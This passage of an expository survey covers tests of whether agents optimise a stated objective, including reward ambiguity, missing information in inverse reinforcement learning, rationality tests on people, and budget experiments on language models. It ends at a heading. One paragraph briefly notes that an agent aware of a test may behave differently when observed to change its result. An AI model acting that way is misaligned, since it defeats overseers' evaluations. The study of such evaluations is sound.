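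Simulations suggest that using the wrong model of an agent can impair inference more than the agent's mistakes do. In *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming Boltzmann rationality for agents with other biases impaired inference far more than the differences between the biases did. One agent in a grid world looked at most four steps ahead, so it went to a nearby reward without considering a better one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice made sense only if the distant reward was not much better.

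A regret test of one stated reward avoids most of this because the observer never infers a reward. A small error in the assumptions has a limited effect on the result, and the observer can allow for that effect by increasing the tolerance. For example, if the stated rewards lie between 0 and 1, using a discount factor of 0.90 when the true one is 0.89 changes the regret by at most 0.91, when the return can be as high as 10.

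### The objective or the agent's competence

So far we have assumed that the agent pursues its objective well, or fails in a way the observer can model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by two unknowns, a reward and a "planner" that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy. For every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

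At least four descriptions fit a sorting program that is optimal for the stated losses:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the policy with the highest return | The stated one |
| Chooses the policy with the lowest return | The stated one with its sign reversed |
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed list of responses | Any reward at all, such as zero |
| Takes whatever action pays most at once | 1 for whatever the program in fact does, 0 for anything else |

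In the second row, the program's objective is to mislabel parts and it is perfectly incompetent, but every label and photograph would be the same. Adding environments does not establish which row is correct. Poor performance on a new line would refute the first two rows together, but no result can refute only one of them. The last two rows are consistent with anything the program does there. This ambiguity differs from the one that Cao and colleagues resolve with a second environment, because they assume a known planner.

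When theories fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any planner and reward that fit the record can generate the policy in one short step, so together they cannot be much simpler than the policy. The last two descriptions in the table require little more than the policy and a few lines of code, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds only a few lines, so an objective cannot be distinguished from its opposite by simplicity.

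For people, they also argue that the description we would consider reasonable is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The description also has to settle questions about rationality that cultures and individuals answer differently, and that the same person may answer differently at different times. This part of the argument is informal, and they label its conclusion a conjecture. The results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the intended description is a single character.

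The same argument doesn't undermine physics, where simplicity favours the laws of nature over a complete list of events because the laws make the description shorter. But if the shortest program for someone's policy works by planning towards goals, the "fixed list" description can contain that whole program and be almost as short. Simplicity may well lead the observer to the right calculation, but it doesn't identify which part of the calculation is the reward and which is the planner.

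Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are plausible, because no observation can supply them. People often agree when they judge one another's motives and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Even a weak assumption can exclude a lot. Assuming that the program does better than chance at its objective, for example, rules out the perfectly incompetent program in the table.

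Another possible reply is to look inside the agent. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong on the AI Alignment Forum whether a complete model of a human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would help only with a further rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. Armstrong deferred his answer to a later post.

The true objective is somewhat easier to identify when the agent is a program. Suppose the observer finds a table of losses in the code, changes the entry for aircraft parts from 6 to 1, and sees the program take fewer photographs of them. The program clearly does not follow a fixed list. But an agent that minimises the reversed reward would respond to the change the same way, so even this experiment requires an assumption about the sign of the reward.

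Tests of optimality make the necessary assumption explicit by fixing the planner. In every row of the table, the program's behaviour has low regret under the stated reward. It is a further claim that the program behaves this way *because* it pursues that reward.

### What a failure refutes

If a rejection is not due to chance, at least one of the observer's assumptions is wrong: that the agent is optimal, that it has the stated objective, that its beliefs are what the observer supposed, or that it had the information and options the observer supposed. If the program labels 90% of toy parts correctly but only 80% of aircraft parts, and fails the test, the failure alone does not show which assumption is wrong.

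| What may be wrong | A possible story |
|---|---|
| Optimality | The program wastes its better strategy on toys |
| Stated objective | It gives a mistake on a toy more weight than one on an aircraft part |
| Beliefs | It thinks that hardly any aircraft parts are faulty |
| Information | The camera over the aircraft line has a scratched lens |
| Options | The aircraft line moves too fast for a second photograph |

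False beliefs can make an agent fail the test badly even when it has the stated objective and pursues it perfectly. Suppose each photograph costs 0.1 and is right 80% of the time, and half the parts on each line are faulty. On the toy line the program has the correct fault rate, takes photographs until one answer leads by two, and gets 94% right. On the aircraft line its estimate of the fault rate is only 1%. By that estimate, calling a part sound without looking has an expected cost of $0.01\times6=0.06$, which is less than the cost of one photograph. It therefore takes none and gets half the aircraft parts wrong.

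Observing the same two lines for longer will not show which assumption failed. The observer has to change one thing at a time, for example by cleaning the lens or telling the program the true share of faulty parts, and then repeat the test. Until then, a failure to optimise is only one possible explanation for the result. Reward inference requires the same caution. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that wrong assumptions about the agent's options can be catastrophic in some cases.

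### Information missing from the record

When an expert fails the test, the most likely explanation may be that the expert saw something that nobody recorded. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the record omits blood pressure, treatment B looks better and the doctors appear to choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

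The effect on a regret test depends on how the observer calculates regret. Suppose the right treatment scores 1 and the wrong one 0. Without knowing blood pressure, the best policy is always to choose B, which scores 0.75 on average. If the observer judges each decision from the recorded information alone, the doctors appear to lose 0.5 each time they choose A, which they do for a quarter of patients, so their average regret is 0.125. But the doctors' actual scores average 1, so subtracting them from the best policy's 0.75 gives a regret of $-0.25$. An agent that clearly beats the supposed optimum must have had information or options that the observer left out.

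An observer can apply NIAS and NIAC without knowing what evidence the agent had about the state, but must know any facts that change the costs. If most of the recorded aircraft parts were cabin trim, where a mistake costs only 1, and the program had this information, then lower accuracy on that line could be optimal.

Benac and colleagues reverse the usual question. They assume that the experts are nearly optimal and compute the smallest perturbation that makes the experts' actions look optimal. They first fit one ordinary reward $\bar r$ to all the recorded behaviour and freeze it. Then they give each trajectory $n$, such as one patient's stay, its own adjustment:

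$$r_n(x,a)=\bar r(x,a)+\sum_{k=1}^K\kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a}.$$

Here $x$ is what the record contains, and $\kappa(x,\mu_k)$ is close to 1 when $x$ is near the point $\mu_k$ and close to 0 when it is far away. Each coefficient $z_{n,k,a}$ makes action $a$ more or less attractive near $\mu_k$. The algorithm penalises large coefficients, and the average sum of their absolute values measures how much information may be missing. The perturbation changes the reward, although Benac and colleagues describe it as perturbing the observations.

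They tested the method on simulated navigation, a brain-tumour treatment simulator, and real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, hiding different amounts of information each time. Accuracy in the table is the share of the experts' actions that the fitted policy matches. For navigation, it is measured only in the regions where the hidden information matters.

| Task | What is hidden or recorded | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy with perturbation | Size of perturbation |
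|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One hidden fact, one decision | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | One hidden fact, two decisions | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Two hidden facts, two decisions | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Tumour simulator | Everything recorded except dormant tissue | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Tumour simulator | Time and two tissue measurements recorded | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
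| Tumour simulator | Only time recorded | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All available variables recorded | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors recorded | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Only time recorded | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation results are the best evidence that the measure works, because the truth is known there. The perturbation more than doubles when two facts are hidden instead of one, but does not grow when a single fact governs two decisions. In intensive care, adding the useful variables cuts the perturbation by more than half, while adding variables of little use barely changes it.

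The gains in accuracy mean less than they seem to, because the algorithm fits each patient's coefficients, 120 of them in the intensive-care task, to the same actions used to measure its accuracy. Benac and colleagues compare the resulting 90% with the 50–60% that earlier methods achieved on this task, but those methods had no separate adjustment for each patient.

More importantly, a doctor's mistake also requires a perturbation to explain it. The 5.63 that remains with all variables recorded could reflect bedside impressions that never reached the database, differences between doctors' aims, or errors, but the assumption of near-optimal experts rules out errors in advance. The measure resembles $\varepsilon_1$, the smallest change that makes a failing record pass, but without a distribution under the null hypothesis it gives no error rates. It measures how much missing information would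 make the experts' decisions near-optimal, and someone who knows the hospital must judge whether that much is plausible.

### Environments outside the test

An observer usually runs a test to learn what the agent will do later, often in different conditions. Suppose one sorting program has a loss of 2 for toys and 6 for aircraft parts, while another has losses of 3 and 9. When the 90% strategy costs 0.4 more than the 80% strategy, both programs use 80% for toys and 90% for aircraft parts, so no amount of data collected at that cost can distinguish them. If the extra cost rises to 0.7, the first program switches to 80% for aircraft parts because the 90% strategy reduces its expected loss by only $0.1\times6=0.6$. The second program stays at 90% because its reduction is 0.9.

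Economists know this problem from Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which Cao and colleagues cite as a reason for identifying rewards. People's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a pattern found under one government policy may not hold under another.

Skalse and Abate show that a reward with the right optimal policies keeps them if only the starting conditions change and every state was already reachable. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor may change arbitrarily, none of the standard models guarantees that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies in the new environment, even when the model is correct in the original one. Observers can learn more by testing in environments that resemble the intended use, or in which the objectives they most want to distinguish lead to different behaviour.

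If people or programs behave differently when someone is recording them, the observed and unobserved settings are different environments, and the test covers only the observed one. More generally, an agent that knows about the test may act to change its result. A longer record or a stricter significance level does not solve this problem, because the error rates apply only to the recorded behaviour.

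## Tests on people: pass rates, power and near-optimal behaviour

Economists have run these tests on people for decades, mostly on purchases under a budget, where Afriat's theorem gives an exact pass or fail. The share of people who pass means little by itself, because people who are not optimising at all may pass almost as often.

### How often a random chooser passes

In the camera example, an hour costs 1 on the toy line and 2 on the aircraft line on the first day, and the prices are reversed on the second. Suppose a program has a budget of 5 each day and spends a random share of it on toys, with every share equally likely. The record fails only if each day's purchase would have been cheaper on the other day. On the first day this requires fewer than 5/3 toy hours out of a possible 5, which has a probability of one third. By symmetry, the probability is the same on the second day, so the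 record fails with probability 1/9, and a program that ignores prices passes 89% of the time.

In 1987, Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by the share of random records that fail it, which is 0.11 for the two-day test. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, trace the idea of modelling irrational behaviour as random choice to Becker in 1962. Beatty and Crawford (2011), following an idea of Selten's, define "predictive success" as the actual pass rate minus the random one. A value near zero means that people pass about as often as random choosers, and a negative value means that they pass less often. If 95% of real programs passed the two-day test, predictive success would be only $0.95-0.89=0.06$. Over ten days, five at each pair of prices, a random program passes only 25% of the time. If 70% of real programs passed that test, predictive success would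 be 0.45, so the lower pass rate would be much better evidence of optimisation.

Predictive success describes a group. To judge a single program, an observer needs to know how much a pass should raise the probability that the program is optimal. An observer who starts with even odds that the program is optimal or random should put the probability of "optimal" at 53% after a pass over two days, 80% after ten days and 97% after twenty.

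These figures depend on what "random" means. If the program randomly chose the ratio of toy hours to total hours instead of the share of spending, the two-day record would fail a quarter of the time, more than doubling the power with the same budgets. Andreoni and Miller (2002) used a bootstrap method that avoids such an arbitrary distribution, although Cherchye and colleagues note that it lacks a theoretical justification.

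Power against random choosers is also a poor guide to power against other choosers. Raising the price ratio from 2 to 10 made it easier to detect a program that always buys more hours on the more expensive line. But it reduced power from 0.11 to 0.008 against a program that spends a random share, because the budgets then left less room for both purchases to be mistakes.

### Grading near misses

A single small inconsistency is enough to fail the exact test, so economists usually also report how bad the inconsistency is. The most popular measure is Afriat's efficiency index. For a number $e$ between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than $e$ times the money spent. Lowering $e$ removes preferences, and the index is the highest $e$ at which no strict cycle remains.

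The program that bought (1, 2) on the first day and (2, 1) on the second spent 5 each day when the other purchase would have cost 4. Both preferences are strict when $5e>4$, so the cycle disappears at $e=0.8$, which is the program's index. One minus the index, 0.2, is the fraction of its budget it could have saved each day. In a longer record, the worst cycle determines the index, however well the agent chose on the other days.

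Researchers have no agreed threshold for "nearly optimal" behaviour. According to Cherchye and colleagues, Varian suggested 0.95 but admitted that his reasons were mainly sentimental. Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv (2007) used 0.90 because most random records in their experiment fell below it. Most other papers use 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99.

A cut-off does limit one error. An agent that always obtains at least the utility that 95% of its budget could have bought has an index of at least 0.95, so a cut-off of 0.95 never rejects it. But the cut-off has no fixed false acceptance rate, because that depends on the number of choices and on how the budgets cross. For the program that spends a random share of its budget on toys, the pass rates are:

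| Length of record | No violation at all | Index of at least 0.95 | Index of at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| 10 days | 25% | 31% | 38% |
| 20 days | 3% | 6% | 9% |

### Making random choice the null hypothesis

Cherchye and colleagues replace the fixed cut-off with one calculated for each person. They test the null hypothesis that the person chooses at random. They define a random consumer as one who draws the proportions in which to buy the goods from a fixed distribution, regardless of prices or income, and then spends the whole budget in those proportions. The observer doesn't need to know the distribution.

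The test keeps each budget in place and shuffles the proportions among them. If the person ignores prices, every shuffled record was as likely as the actual one. The p-value is therefore the share of shuffled records, including the actual one, whose efficiency index is at least as high as the person's. This limits the error rate exactly for a record of any length. When there are too many possible orders to check them all, Cherchye and colleagues sample 10,000.

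Suppose a program always buys three hours on the cheaper line for every hour on the more expensive one. Over six days, three at each pair of prices, there are 20 ways to assign its two sets of proportions to the days, and only the actual assignment has no cycle. The p-value is therefore $1/20$, just low enough to reject random choice at the 5% level. With the days still split equally between the two pairs of prices, the p-value is $1/252$, or 0.004, over ten days but one half over two days, so two days can never be enough to reject random choice. A program that always buys two hours on the more expensive line for every hour on the cheaper one has a p-value of 1, because every reordering does at least as well.

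Cherchye and colleagues constructed an example with nine purchases in which the index is 0.984 and 2.49% of the 362,880 possible orderings score at least as high. This consumer would easily pass the usual 0.95 cut-off, but random choice can be rejected only at the 5% level, not the 1% level.

This test cannot distinguish some optimisers from random consumers. If a program can use two kinds of camera hour only in equal numbers, it will buy equal numbers at any prices, and shuffling changes nothing. Cherchye and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that more of any good is always better. They also describe a household in which Ann always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, Bob does the opposite, and chance decides who goes shopping. Each may be optimising, but together they form a perfect random consumer.

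Rejecting random choice is also a weaker conclusion than "nearly optimal", because the alternative hypothesis allows any positive efficiency level. The rejection does not rule out agents that are neither random nor nearly optimal. For example, with enough independent choices and enough variation in prices, the test will eventually distinguish someone who settles for the utility that half the budget could have bought from a random consumer. The p-value for "not optimal" from the sampling problem can support a stronger conclusion, because its null hypothesis covers every non-optimal policy.

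| Null hypothesis | Error that the significance level limits | Error that it does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | Rejecting an optimal agent | Accepting a non-optimal one |
| The agent chooses at random | Declaring a random chooser nearly optimal | Declaring some other non-optimal agent nearly optimal |
| The agent is non-optimal in any way | Certifying a non-optimal agent | Failing to certify an optimal one |

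The test needs a moderately long record. In simulations with two goods and agents consistent with an efficiency level of 0.95, it rejected random choice at the 5% level in 8% of records with eight choices, 44% with ten and 90% with fourteen. More goods help a great deal. With sixteen goods, eight choices were enough for 95%. (Each figure comes from 100 simulated records, so it can easily be off by several points.)

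### Giving experiments and supermarket baskets

Cherchye and colleagues applied their test to data from a laboratory experiment by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in which each subject made 50 choices about how to divide money. 76 subjects each split the money with one other person, and 65 each split it with two others. The amount a subject had to give up to pass on a given sum varied from choice to choice and served as the price.

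They also used scanner data on the food purchases of 494 consumers between June 1991 and June 1993, grouped into 430 goods and up to 26 four-week periods. The table gives the share of people for whom the test rejected random choice.

| Significance level | Giving to one person | Giving to two people | Food purchases | Food purchases, quasi-linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 94% | 40% | 49% |
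| 5% | 82% | 92% | 30% | 39% |
| 1% | 72% | 83% | 10% | 24% |

These figures come from the 2021 draft of the paper that became *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2025).

The food purchases show that the index can be misleading. Only 16% of consumers pass the exact test, but the median index is 0.97 and the mean 0.95, which suggests nearly optimal behaviour even though the permutation test cannot distinguish 70% of the consumers from random ones at the 5% level. More than half of the sample clears the 0.95 cut-off, so at least a fifth clears it without significant evidence against random choice. The group as a whole is clearly not random, because the test rejects random choice for close to 150 of the 494 consumers, compared with about 25 expected if all of them chose randomly.

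The last column shows results for a narrower hypothesis, quasi-linear utility, in which an extra dollar left over for other things is always worth the same. This rules out many patterns that ordinary utility maximisation allows. Consumers fit this model worse, with a median index of 0.84, and more than three quarters of them would fall below a cut-off of 0.90. But random records fit it even worse, so the evidence against random choice is stronger for the model with the lower index. Relying on the conventional cut-offs would have led to the opposite conclusion.

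### Paying people to count balls

NIAS and NIAC apply to people who have to find something out before they answer. In three experiments from a 2014 working paper, Caplin and Dean showed students at New York University a screen with 100 red and blue balls. The number of red balls was the state, and the best answer depended on it. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get every answer right. Each student did four versions of the task 50 times, and one randomly chosen question determined their pay.

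In the first experiment, the screen had either 49 or 51 red balls with equal probability, and a correct answer was worth 2, 10, 20 or 30 dollars. This is the sorting program's problem with four lines instead of two, and NIAC again requires that accuracy never fall as the reward rises. Average accuracy rose from 62% at the lowest reward to 77% at the highest, which is consistent with optimal attention.

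The second experiment added an option that made knowing the state more valuable. Students first chose between a safe 23 dollars and a gamble that paid 21 or 25 dollars. Caplin and Dean then added a third option that paid up to 40 dollars in the state where the gamble paid 21. Students now chose the original gamble more often in its good state (39% of the time, up from 23%), because they had more reason to learn the state. Models with random tastes but fixed attention cannot explain this, since in them a new option can never make an old one more likely to be chosen.

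In the third experiment, the reward for telling 29 red balls from 31 varied separately from the reward for telling 69 from 71. NIAC predicts that students will concentrate on whichever distinction pays more.

| Experiment | Students | No significant violation of NIAS | No significant violation of NIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the reward | 46 | all but one | 83% |
| Additional option | 45 | 91% | 65% |
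| Which states matter | 24 | 92% | 79% |

Caplin and Dean used regressions to compare choice frequencies, with a significance level of 10% for individual students. The null hypothesis is that the student satisfies the condition, so the last two columns include everyone whose violations were too small or too uncertain to detect. If a student's accuracy really fell from 70% to 60% when the reward rose, a two-sided comparison with 50 answers at each reward would detect the fall only about 28% of the time. The test can also produce false positives. There are six pairs of rewards to compare, and without a correction for multiple comparisons, a student with the same accuracy at every reward could show a significant violation up to 30% of the time. The 17% who violated NIAC in the first experiment may therefore include some consistent students.

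Caplin and Dean also found that real students lost much less money through violations than simulated students whose choice frequencies were random numbers. In the first experiment, a simulated student satisfies NIAS in all four versions with probability $1/16$ and has accuracies in the right order with probability $1/24$, so only one in 384 passes both conditions exactly. This makes the test far harder to pass by chance than the two-day shopping test.

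A student who tosses a coin for every answer still passes the test, because being right half the time at every reward satisfies both conditions with equality. Under the model, this student finds that looking is not worth the effort. A random chooser is a useful benchmark only if the hypothesis under test rules out that kind of randomness.

### Rational attention with a particular cost

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, repeated the experiment on rewards but paid subjects in points, each of which raised the chance of winning a 40-dollar prize by one percentage point. NIAC requires the observer to know the subject's utility, and 20 dollars may not be worth twice as much to a subject as 10, but the value of these points is proportional to their number if people maximise expected utility. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and 81% of subjects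 showed no significant violation of either NIAS or NIAC. Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, varied the rewards in finer steps, and again most subjects' performance did not fall as rewards rose.

Another of their experiments tests NIAS more severely by varying the probability of each state. Suppose state 1 has a probability of 85%, and a subject who ignores this gives the right answer 80% of the time in both states. When this subject answers "state 2", the true state is state 1 in 59% of cases, so "state 1" would have been the better answer. Dean and Neligh told the subjects the probabilities and found little neglect of them. NIAC does not restrict behaviour in this experiment, because the model allows the cost of information to depend on the initial probabilities.

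Subjects did much less well on these tests when Dean and Neligh specified the cost of attention. A popular choice is the entropy cost described earlier, which has one unknown number for each person. Under this cost, the log-odds of a correct answer in the experiment on rewards should be proportional to the reward. A subject with 60% accuracy at 5 points would then need 96% at 40 points and 99.95% at 95 points. Subjects typically responded less strongly to rewards than the entropy model predicts. They also found it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, although the model implies that states with the same payoffs are equally easy to recognise. In the final article, Dean and Neligh (2023) conclude that a more flexible cost function fits best.

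So the same people can pass as optimisers when the attention cost is unspecified but fail when it is specified. The laboratory results support hypothesis (a) for a broad class of costs, but not the specific entropy cost, which is closer to hypothesis (b).

### Comments on YouTube

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy took the test out of the laboratory in the journal version of their paper, with data on YouTube videos from April 2007 to May 2015. (The abstract gives the number of videos as about 190,000, but the analysis itself uses about 140,000.) They treat the users who respond to a video as one agent:

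| Part of the model | YouTube data |
|---|---|
| Environment | One of 18 video categories, such as news or gaming |
| State | More or fewer than 10,000 views after one day |
| Action | One of six combinations of few or many comments with a negative, neutral or positive balance of likes after two days |
| Stopping costs | Unknown, and free to differ between categories |

The data pass NIAS and NIAC with a margin of 0.00185, measured as a fraction of the largest cost. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy call this a high margin and conclude that user engagement is consistent with optimal stopping. But almost any set of action policies passes when the costs are unconstrained, with some positive margin whenever the policies and the revealed posteriors differ. To judge whether 0.00185 is high, we would need to know what margin random policies achieve, which Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy do not report.

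The model is also hard to apply here. A video with more viewers tends to collect more comments even if nobody is optimising anything, and the "action" is the combined behaviour of many people who may want different things.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also used the estimated costs to predict behaviour. They randomly assigned 80% of the videos to estimation and 20% to testing, and kept the nine categories with enough videos. They tried two ways of choosing a single set of costs. For both, the total variation distance between predicted and actual action policies, which ranges from 0 to 1, was below 0.3 in seven of the nine categories. They describe this as high accuracy, though a distance of 0.3 would mean that the prediction puts 30% of the probability on the wrong actions.

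The prediction method largely explains the success. It starts from the action frequencies in the estimation data and recalculates the revealed posterior using the share of popular videos in the test data. It changes an action only if another has a lower expected cost under that posterior. NIAS guarantees that no other action has a lower expected cost in the estimation data. After a random split, the share of popular videos is nearly the same in both parts, so the prediction will usually repeat the old frequencies. An observer could make almost the same prediction without using costs, by assuming that the test videos in each category resemble the estimation videos. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy do not compare their method with this simpler rule.

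Accurate predictions of this kind show that behaviour is stable within each category. A habit can be as stable as an optimal policy, and easier to predict than a policy that responds to changing costs. Prediction would be better evidence of optimality if the observer estimated the costs in some environments and correctly predicted how behaviour changes in a new one with known costs. The YouTube model cannot make such a prediction because it gives every category its own costs, so the estimates for music do not constrain those for gaming.

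## Tests on artificial systems

Language models are convenient subjects for these tests because an observer can ask one the same question a thousand times, control every word it reads, and start each trial with no memory of earlier ones. Most studies so far have borrowed the economists' budget experiments, so they test hypothesis (a), that some objective explains the choices.

### Language models with a budget

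In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models to divide 100 points between two accounts in each of 25 rounds. The value of a point in each account changed from round to round. In the risk version, chance decided which account paid out. In the social version, one account belonged to another player. Each model played the 25 rounds 100 times, and the table gives its average efficiency index.

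| Model | One question at a time (risk / social) | All 25 in one prompt (risk / social) | Multiple choice (risk / social) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

People in comparable experiments score between 0.86 and 0.98 on average. The two large models score higher than that in every format, while the two small ones are consistent only when questions are asked one at a time with open answers. Wang and colleagues compare averages and do not test each run against a null hypothesis. Simulated random choosers scored significantly lower than all four models, but this comparison does not show how often a random chooser would pass.

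The design comes from *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Chen, Liu and colleagues also gave the model choices between money now and money in a month, and between meat and tomatoes. They applied the exact test, whose null hypothesis is that the model maximises some utility function.

| Domain | Runs out of 100 with no violation | Average index | Index with prices reworded | Index with 11 fixed options | Fitted weight | Fitted curvature |
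|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 | 0.508 | 0.488 |
| Time | 89 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.504 | 0.466 |
| Social | 81 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 | 0.512 | 0.520 |
| Food | 92 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 | 0.501 | 0.491 |

Chen and colleagues estimated one false acceptance rate. Of the simulated choosers that picked a random point on each budget line, 99.9% violated the conditions over 25 rounds, so the test would accept only about one in 1,000 choosers of that kind. They also gave the tasks to 347 people, whose average index was lower than the model's in every domain.

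### Simple rules that pass

The last two columns of the table, which give the parameters of a utility function that Chen and colleagues fitted to the choices, suggest another explanation for the high scores. The weight is the importance of the first good relative to the second (in the risk tasks, of the better outcome), and the curvature measures how readily the chooser gives up one for the other. Among people, the weights ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and the curvatures from 0.33 to 0.98, depending on the domain. For GPT-3.5, both are close to 0.5 whether the choices involve lottery payoffs, payment dates, money for other people or tomatoes.

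With both numbers at exactly one half, the utility ranks bundles in the same way as $\sqrt{x_A}+\sqrt{x_B}$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the amounts of the two goods. Dividing the points in proportion to the exchange rates maximises this utility under a budget. If a point buys three units of A or one unit of B, the best division is 75 points on A and 25 on B. A program that copied the two rates from the prompt and divided 100 in that ratio would pass every time, whatever the goods were. GPT-3.5's choices look much like those of such a program, though the estimates do not prove that it worked this way.

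A rule that spends half the points on each good, whatever the prices, also passes the test, because it is optimal for the utility $x_Ax_B$. Chen and colleagues also checked that the model bought less of a good when its price rose, in case its choices simply clustered in one place. The half-and-half rule passes this check perfectly, because half the points buy fewer units of a good when it costs more. The test's false acceptance rate against such rules is 100%.

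A system following such a rule does maximise a utility in the only sense that Afriat's theorem covers, which is why a pass supports so little. An extreme case is *GARP-EFM*, in which Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) generated artificial shopping histories to train Chronos-2, Amazon's forecasting model. For each of 50,000 artificial consumers, their algorithm drew a random purchase in each of 50 periods, redrawing until the history so far satisfied Afriat's conditions. They describe the result as data from utility-maximising agents, and some utility does explain each history, but the algorithm never maximised one.

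The training cut the error in predicting 154 real people's next purchases by 31%, and by 17–18% over longer horizons. Yet only 20 of those people passed the exact test themselves. A model of optimising behaviour can evidently predict people who do not quite optimise, so good predictions are not strong evidence of optimality either.

### The same budget in other words

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues stated prices as the number of units that one point buys. When they stated how many points one unit costs, the budgets stayed the same but the average index fell in every domain. In the social tasks it dropped to 0.698, and 88% of runs scored below 0.90. Offering only 11 options on the budget line, rather than the whole line, also lowered the scores. Both changes also made people less consistent, but the drop was smaller.

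Chen and colleagues conjecture that the model defaults to phrases common in its training text: "50-50" when the price format is unfamiliar, and "all or nothing" when it sees a list of options. Always splitting spending evenly would not lower the score, and neither would always spending everything on the first good, so the low scores must come from switching between such responses or from arithmetic errors.

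The evidence is mixed on whether assigning a model a role changes its consistency. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a person of a given age, sex, education or ethnic group, and its consistency did not change. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect in any of 14 such conditions, some of which specified an occupation. But Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave models the roles of biotechnology experts and economists. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that this substantially reduced compliance with Afriat's conditions.

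Whether a model's answers should count against it when they change with the wording depends on what the observer takes the agent to be. Andrews proposes to fix one role for each batch of questions, describe each budget in several ways, and count every contradiction between descriptions as a violation. This makes the test harder to pass with a rule tied to the prompt's format, since the rule will break when the format changes. An observer who treats each wording as a separate environment would accept the contradictory answers, but would have no grounds for predicting the model's answers under a new wording.

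A model's answers can seem contradictory even when its ranking of actions is stable. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that, on moral questions, GPT-4o rarely chose the action that respected sanctity when it had six actions to choose from, but agreed with that action comparatively often when asked about it alone. A stable ranking could produce both results if the action is acceptable but ranks below others. To expose a real inconsistency, the questions must allow a combination of answers that no single ranking could explain.

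Andrews also suggests using the size of the violations as a penalty in training. That could make models more coherent, but a model that had learned to satisfy Afriat's conditions on budget questions would then pass the test because of its training, whatever it pursued elsewhere. He stresses that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs and aims.

### Are the answers independent?

The error bounds for finite records assume independent trials under a fixed policy. Separate requests to an unchanged model nearly meet this assumption if the model chooses its words partly at random. Chen and colleagues' main experiment set the temperature to zero, so the model gives its most probable answer each time. Repeating an identical prompt therefore adds almost no information, and the 100 runs are informative only to the extent that their prices differ.

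Wang and colleagues instead used each model's default temperature, but they included the whole dialogue so far with each question. A model could copy the proportions from its last answer, so 25 consistent choices might reflect one decision and 24 repetitions. Afriat's exact test is unaffected because it doesn't require independence, but a p-value that treats the 25 choices as independent could be far too small.

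Differences in wording cause a similar problem. Suppose a language model replaces the sorting program, and its accuracy varies between wordings of the instructions with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With 20 wordings, the standard error of its average accuracy is at least 1.1 points, even after a million answers to each. The Hoeffding margin for 20 million independent answers would be about 0.03 points at the 95% level, which is far too narrow for a claim about wordings in general.

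For short answers, an observer can avoid sampling. Before a language model picks a token, it computes a score for every candidate and converts the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats these scores as utilities when the model must answer with a single token, such as the label of an option. The conversion uses the same formula as the conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice with random tastes. An observer who reads the scores knows the action policy for that prompt exactly, without the sampling error discussed in earlier sections.

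Evidence of preferences has to come from comparing prompts. The match between the formulas is not enough, because any set of positive probabilities fits a logit if the utilities may change with the prompt. The paper checks six properties, including transitivity and the requirement that adding a third option leave the odds between the first two unchanged. The models handled economic content like textbook rational agents, but this did not imply invariance to economically irrelevant features. An observer who knows the policy perfectly for one prompt may still not know how it changes when the labels change.

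### Moral choices tested against chance

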